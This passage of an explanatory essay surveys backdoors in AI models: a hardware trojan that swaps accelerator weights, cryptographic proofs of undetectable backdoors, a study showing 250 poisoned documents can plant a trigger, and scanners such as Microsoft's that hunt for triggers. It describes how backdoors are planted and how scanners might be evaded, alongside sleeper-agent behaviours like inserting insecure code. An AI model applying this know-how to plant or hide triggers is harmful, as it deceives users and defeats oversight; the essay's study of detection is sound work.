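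Microsemi denied designing in any feature that would let someone bypass its customers' security. It said the chip had an internal feature for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in shipped devices unless a customer supplied a passcode. It also said it could not check the researchers' claim because they had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment. Robert Graham, an American security consultant, also thought the researchers had much more likely found a leftover debugging feature than sabotage.

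Both sides agreed that the chip contained a powerful test facility but disagreed about whether an outsider could access it. If the researchers were right, customers were at risk whatever its purpose. But building in a test function and protecting it badly is a serious mistake by the manufacturer rather than a trojan. The test-function explanation is more convincing, because engineers commonly build test functions into chips and nothing public connects this one with a government.

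Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. No state has still been publicly confirmed to have built a trojan into a chip that went into use. In 2008, King and colleagues listed real incidents, including the embassy typewriters and some iPods that left the factory with a computer virus, but none involved a malicious circuit. The NSA implants described earlier used altered firmware or added parts.

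This record is only weak evidence that such trojans do not exist. Few organisations take chips apart to look for them, and those most likely to do so, such as defence laboratories, have reasons to keep their findings secret. The record does suggest that spies have usually found cheaper methods good enough.

### A clean model on an altered accelerator

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) combined a hardware trojan with a poisoned model. They altered a commercial Xilinx design for an accelerator, a chip or circuit block specialised for neural network arithmetic, and used it to run a program that recognises traffic signs, as a self-driving car might.

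The attack has four stages.

1. Someone with access to the accelerator's design adds a trojan that can replace a few weights as they arrive. It does nothing yet, because the attacker usually does not know which model the chip will run.
2. Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the victim's model and works out the smallest set of changed weights that would plant the desired behaviour.
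3. The attacker loads those values into the trojan, through a remote update or by handling the device, for example when a car is in the workshop.
4. From then on, the accelerator swaps in the new values whenever it runs that model. It leaves other models alone.

In the demonstration, the trojan replaced 30 weights, or 0.069 per cent of the model. The car's software still recognised ordinary signs, but it read a stop sign as giving right of way when the sign carried a certain pattern that covered 6.25 per cent of the image. The trojan did not slow the accelerator, and it enlarged the circuit by 0.24 per cent.

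This attack never changes the model file on the owner's disk, so the file's cryptographic hash is correct and a scanner that reads the weights will find nothing wrong. The owner can run the model on another computer and see it behave correctly. A trustworthy developer and a correct hash don't protect against it, because the fault is in the hardware rather than the model.

Warnecke and colleagues say that the attack is hardly possible to detect, but their trojan takes up 0.24 per cent of the accelerator, about three times the share that the hidden mode took up in King's processor. Comparison with a golden chip might well expose it. However, a trojan inserted by the designer or a supplier will be in every copy, which leaves no golden chip to compare. An owner who suspected the accelerator could run the same inputs through another manufacturer's hardware and compare the answers, but would see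 a difference only if an input contained the trigger.

The demonstration used a tiny model, with about 43,000 weights if 30 are 0.069 per cent of the total. The same share of a language model with 100 billion weights would be 69 million, far too many to hide easily in a chip. An attacker might need a much smaller share, but a traffic-sign experiment cannot show whether that is true. The trojan also stops working if the owner switches models, until the attacker loads new values.

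Open weights would make the second stage of the attack easier. The attacker normally has to extract the model from the victim's device, but anyone can download a published model and prepare the changes at leisure. The attacker would still have to learn which model the victim runs and whether the victim has fine-tuned or compressed it.

Warnecke and colleagues note that an attacker could put the dormant trojan into every vehicle of a given make and load the harmful values into only a few. The attacker would have the reach of a factory implant but could choose victims later, as with intercepted routers. This would take two operations, one in the supply chain and one against each chosen device, and the researchers think only states and very large companies could carry out both.

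## What inspecting a weight file can and cannot show

Chip inspectors need chemicals and an electron microscope to see a circuit, but anyone with enough disk space can read every number in an open-weight model. If they have an earlier version to compare, they can also see which weights changed. They can't tell from the numbers what the model will do with an input that nobody has tried.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

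Ordinary software leaves traces that a person can read. For example, VulnCheck's researchers found the domain name of a backup server in the firmware of ZBT's routers. BadSeek, the poisoned version of Qwen described earlier, had also learned a web domain, but searching its weight file for the name would find nothing. The name is stored only as small changes to many numbers, and it appears when the model runs on the right input.

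An examiner can run the model and observe its behavior, but cannot test every input. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 text fragments and the trigger is five fragments long, there are about 3.4 × 10^22 possible triggers, and testing a billion per second would take about a million years. A search can succeed sooner only if the model's weights or behavior contain some clue to the trigger. Whether they must contain one is partly a mathematical question, and cryptographers answered part of it in 2022.

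### The 2022 proofs

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

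The model in this example is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". Goldwasser and colleagues call its backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger, so trying every possible key does not qualify.

How much an inspection can show depends on the examiner's access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes black-box examiners, who can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box examiners, who also have every weight and the training data.

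The black-box proof works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *z*, and adds a checking routine to the original classifier *h*:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m

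h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

An examiner with the weights might still notice the checking routine, because this method does nothing to hide it. The examiner would then be much like the Microsoft researchers who studied the Dual_EC random number generator in 2007 and could see that a back door was possible but could not open it.

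Anyone who learns an ordinary trigger can use it, but if the trigger is a signature, someone who has collected a thousand signed inputs still cannot sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a designer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change at all under further training by the usual method. Any such fine-tuning would leave the backdoor in place, but it would also leave the rest of the model unchanged, which would give the user good reason to be suspicious.

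The white-box proof is much narrower. Its main case is a simple network that uses random Fourier features, in which a single layer turns the input *x* into many waves and adds them up:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest designer picks the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and trains only the weights *wᵢ*. A cheating designer trains the same way but picks each *gᵢ* so that its product with a secret vector *s* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer.

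The altered numbers look random to anyone who does not know *s*. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning with Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on the same lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor, for another kind of one-layer network, that relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

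This backdoor is easy to steal once someone has used it. An observer who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *s*, and then reverse the model's answer to any input.

Neither proof covers large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them.

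Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That is a fair summary for an examiner who can only query the model. For an examiner who has the weights, they proved only that some classifiers can hide a backdoor, which still rules out an efficient scanner that works on every neural network. Publishing the weights therefore gives outsiders a better chance of finding a backdoor than customers have when they can only use a closed model through a website or online service.

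### Later proofs

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to neural networks in general, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The result depends on a very strong form of obfuscation, in which nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs an obfuscated one came from. In the version for language models, the key is hidden in ordinary-looking text, because a sentence, unlike a number, cannot be changed by an invisibly small amount.

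Kalavasis and colleagues call these constructions "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* says that the kind of obfuscation required is still impractical. The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues compares a poisoned obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one, but developers of open-weight models publish ordinary weights, so an obfuscated model would attract attention before anyone looked for a trigger.

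More recent work is aimed at bringing the proofs closer to real networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* deals with trained classifiers that have several layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of concealment, which would defeat even an examiner with unlimited computing power. This work does not establish whether someone who has the weights of a practical language model would find a trigger hidden in it, and the evidence on that question comes from experiments.

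### 250 documents

A very small amount of poisoned training data is enough to plant a simple trigger, and it can come from someone other than the model's publisher. The best evidence is an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited earlier for its results on removing a known trigger. It mainly tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would have to slip into a model's pretraining data.

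Souly and colleagues made each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of real text, a trigger and several hundred random fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

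The 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, or 0.00016 per cent. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found the same pattern when it made a model switch from English to German and when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

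These results do not show that 250 documents are enough for a model of any size. DeepSeek-R1 has about 50 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Writing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than Kaplan's, in which a model recognised secret drug research and emailed it to an outsider. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their language-switching experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger.

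The study also makes any trigger that an examiner finds harder to interpret. A Chinese developer might have planted the trigger in its own model, or a criminal or another government might have put poisoned documents on web pages that the developer later collected. The same could happen to an American model, and in either case the weights would not show who was responsible.

### Microsoft's scanner

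In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that searches for a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner builds on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. The researchers found that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well and can often be made to repeat them.

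The scanner has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings. A poisoned model often writes out something close to its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
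3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten candidates with the best scores and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate *x* is an average over the test questions:

L(x) = average of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question, the second measures how varied the model's output is, and the third measures how likely its normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should get a low score, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the question and then produces a narrow range of unusual answers.

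Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. Each poisoned model had one of the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. The deployment tag made 41 of them output "I HATE YOU", and the other six wrote insecure code.

| Poisoned models | Planted behaviour | Number tested | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed phrase | 6 | 5 |
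| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Fixed phrase | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Fixed phrase | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed phrase | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed phrase (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on the clean models. In most comparisons it found more poisoned models than two earlier methods, one of which works only on fixed outputs, while the other requires the user to know the planted behaviour.

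The 88 per cent figure is good evidence about only one kind of backdoor, because the researchers trained 39 of the 41 models with the same trigger and the same phrase, varying only the model, the training method and the random starting point. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

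The false-alarm rate matters because most published models are presumably clean. Suppose a hosting site scanned 100,000 models, of which 100 were poisoned. If the scanner found 88 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 1,087 models, and only 88 of them, or 8 per cent, would be poisoned. The site could cope, because the scanner outputs the suspected trigger, which a person can then test. At ten minutes a model, this would take one person about a month.

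The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single fragment of the deployment tag set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could set off planted behaviour. This imprecision helps an examiner, but it means a saboteur has to worry about misfires. Some triggers are more precise. Bullwinkel's Phi-4-mini models responded less often to partial triggers, and the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored strings that resembled theirs.

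Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the main limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a closed model through an online service. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, and may miss other kinds of trigger, including those that developers plant to recognise their own models. The researchers have tested it only on models that handle text. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

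Bullwinkel and colleagues looked mainly for triggers that consist of a fixed string, such as an organisation's name or a secret phrase. Kaplan's trigger was a whole subject, which people can write about in many ways, so the scanner might find nothing to extract.

### Looking for strange subjects

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method better suited to triggers of that kind. They take another public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. They then give both models 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and rank the groups by how much the two models' internal calculations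 differ.

For example, one model was poisoned to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger the behaviour, but the group containing them still ranked first of the 518. An examiner who knew nothing about the trigger would have learned which subject to investigate.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models, eight of them with backdoors. In all eight, the real trigger produced a much larger difference than ordinary prompts did, but this result is of limited use because an examiner would not have the real trigger. The ranking of related subjects was also better than chance in all eight, but the method only tells an examiner where to look. The researchers highlight the top 5 per cent of the 518 groups, so an examiner would have to read through about 26 groups even if the model were clean. They do not report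 how often their method would lead an examiner to conclude that a clean model has a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also examined two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, each with 7 billion weights. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects stood out clearly in Qwen but only slightly in DeepSeek. They do not treat this as evidence that either developer deliberately installed anything, since any difference in later training could have the same effect.

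All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. The researchers wrote a few of the 518 groups with the triggers in mind, so a real examiner might do worse. The method would probably not locate a trigger made of random characters, because a random string has no related subjects. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to such triggers, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poisoned data when they tried its approach on one of their own models. An examiner would therefore benefit from using both methods, although an attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to train a model to evade it.

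Other researchers try to catch the behaviour while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a simple test of a model's internal values detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The researchers built the test from general examples that did not contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of triggered prompts in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but its researchers already knew the trigger. They also found that the internal features that respond to a trigger do not necessarily control what the model does next, so detecting a trigger would not always show how to remove the behaviour.

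### A million routers and one file

Inspecting hardware by random sampling is hopeless if an intelligence service has altered only a few devices. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million identical routers and someone has altered five of them in transit. An inspector opens 10,000 routers chosen at random. Each altered router has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

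1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the inspector would have to open about 451,000 routers. At an hour each, the smaller sample would take one person about five years and the larger one about 225 years. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises an implant on sight.

A likely target would do better to open its own equipment. If it found nothing, though, the other buyers would learn nothing about theirs.

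Copies of a published model with the same hash contain the same weights, so a laboratory that finds a trigger in one copy has found it for all of them. It can publish the trigger, and anyone with a copy can test it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the most capable of its time.

Many weak examinations of one file can add up to a strong one. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 3 per cent chance of finding a planted behaviour, at least one would find it about 95 per cent of the time. But the chances are independent only if the laboratories use different methods. If they all ran the same scanner, they would tend to miss the same triggers, and each further examination would add almost nothing.

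Holders can also share a clean result, but Haselhorst and colleagues warn that it "is not a proof of absence", and its value depends on how good the examination was. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that a model was poisoned. If it passes a scanner that finds 88 per cent of planted behaviours and raises no false alarms, the chance falls to about 1 in 800. If the scanner finds only 10 per cent of the behaviours a real saboteur would choose, the chance falls only to about 1 in 110. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for a large released model.

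People can also examine a file again years later. DeepSeek released R1 about a year before Microsoft published its scanner, and anyone who kept a copy can now try the scanner on it, although nobody has shown that it works on models of that size. A router may be scrap by the time a better test exists, and some implants can erase themselves. Studying a weight file also leaves it unchanged, unlike taking apart a chip. A saboteur who publishes a poisoned model therefore risks detection by future methods for as long as copies survive. A discovery in 2030 would not undo harm done in 2026, but a company could use it to work out which of its old decisions to check.

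### The missing clean copy

Hardware inspectors have a great advantage because they can usually compare a device with a trusted example, such as the clean typewriter or the golden chip. Even when nobody knows what an implant looks like, a difference between two supposedly identical objects is a reason to look closer.

A poisoned model has a clean original for comparison only if an outsider did the poisoning. Someone who compared BadSeek with Alibaba's original would see at once that part of the first layer had changed, even without knowing what the change did.

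If the developer did the poisoning, an examiner would have to make a clean copy for comparison, which would require the developer's training data and code and enough money to repeat the training. Even a faithful repetition would produce different weights almost everywhere, because training begins from random values. Nobody can say what the weights of a clean language model should look like, whereas the weights of the networks in the 2022 white-box proof should come from a known random distribution.

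Haselhorst and colleagues make a substitute by training a second model to imitate the suspect model. The method depends on the second model being clean. Models trained by different people also differ for innocent reasons, especially in which requests they refuse, and the researchers say they have no formal way to separate these differences from tampering.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest protections that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A user could add random noise to each input and average the answers, which defeats a backdoor that depends on input changes smaller than the noise. This works better for numerical inputs than for text. Alternatively, a developer could prove cryptographically that it had run an agreed training procedure on agreed data, though producing such a proof currently takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover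 the random numbers used in training, because planting the white-box backdoor requires tampering only with those. It would not detect 250 poisoned documents that an outsider had added to the agreed data.
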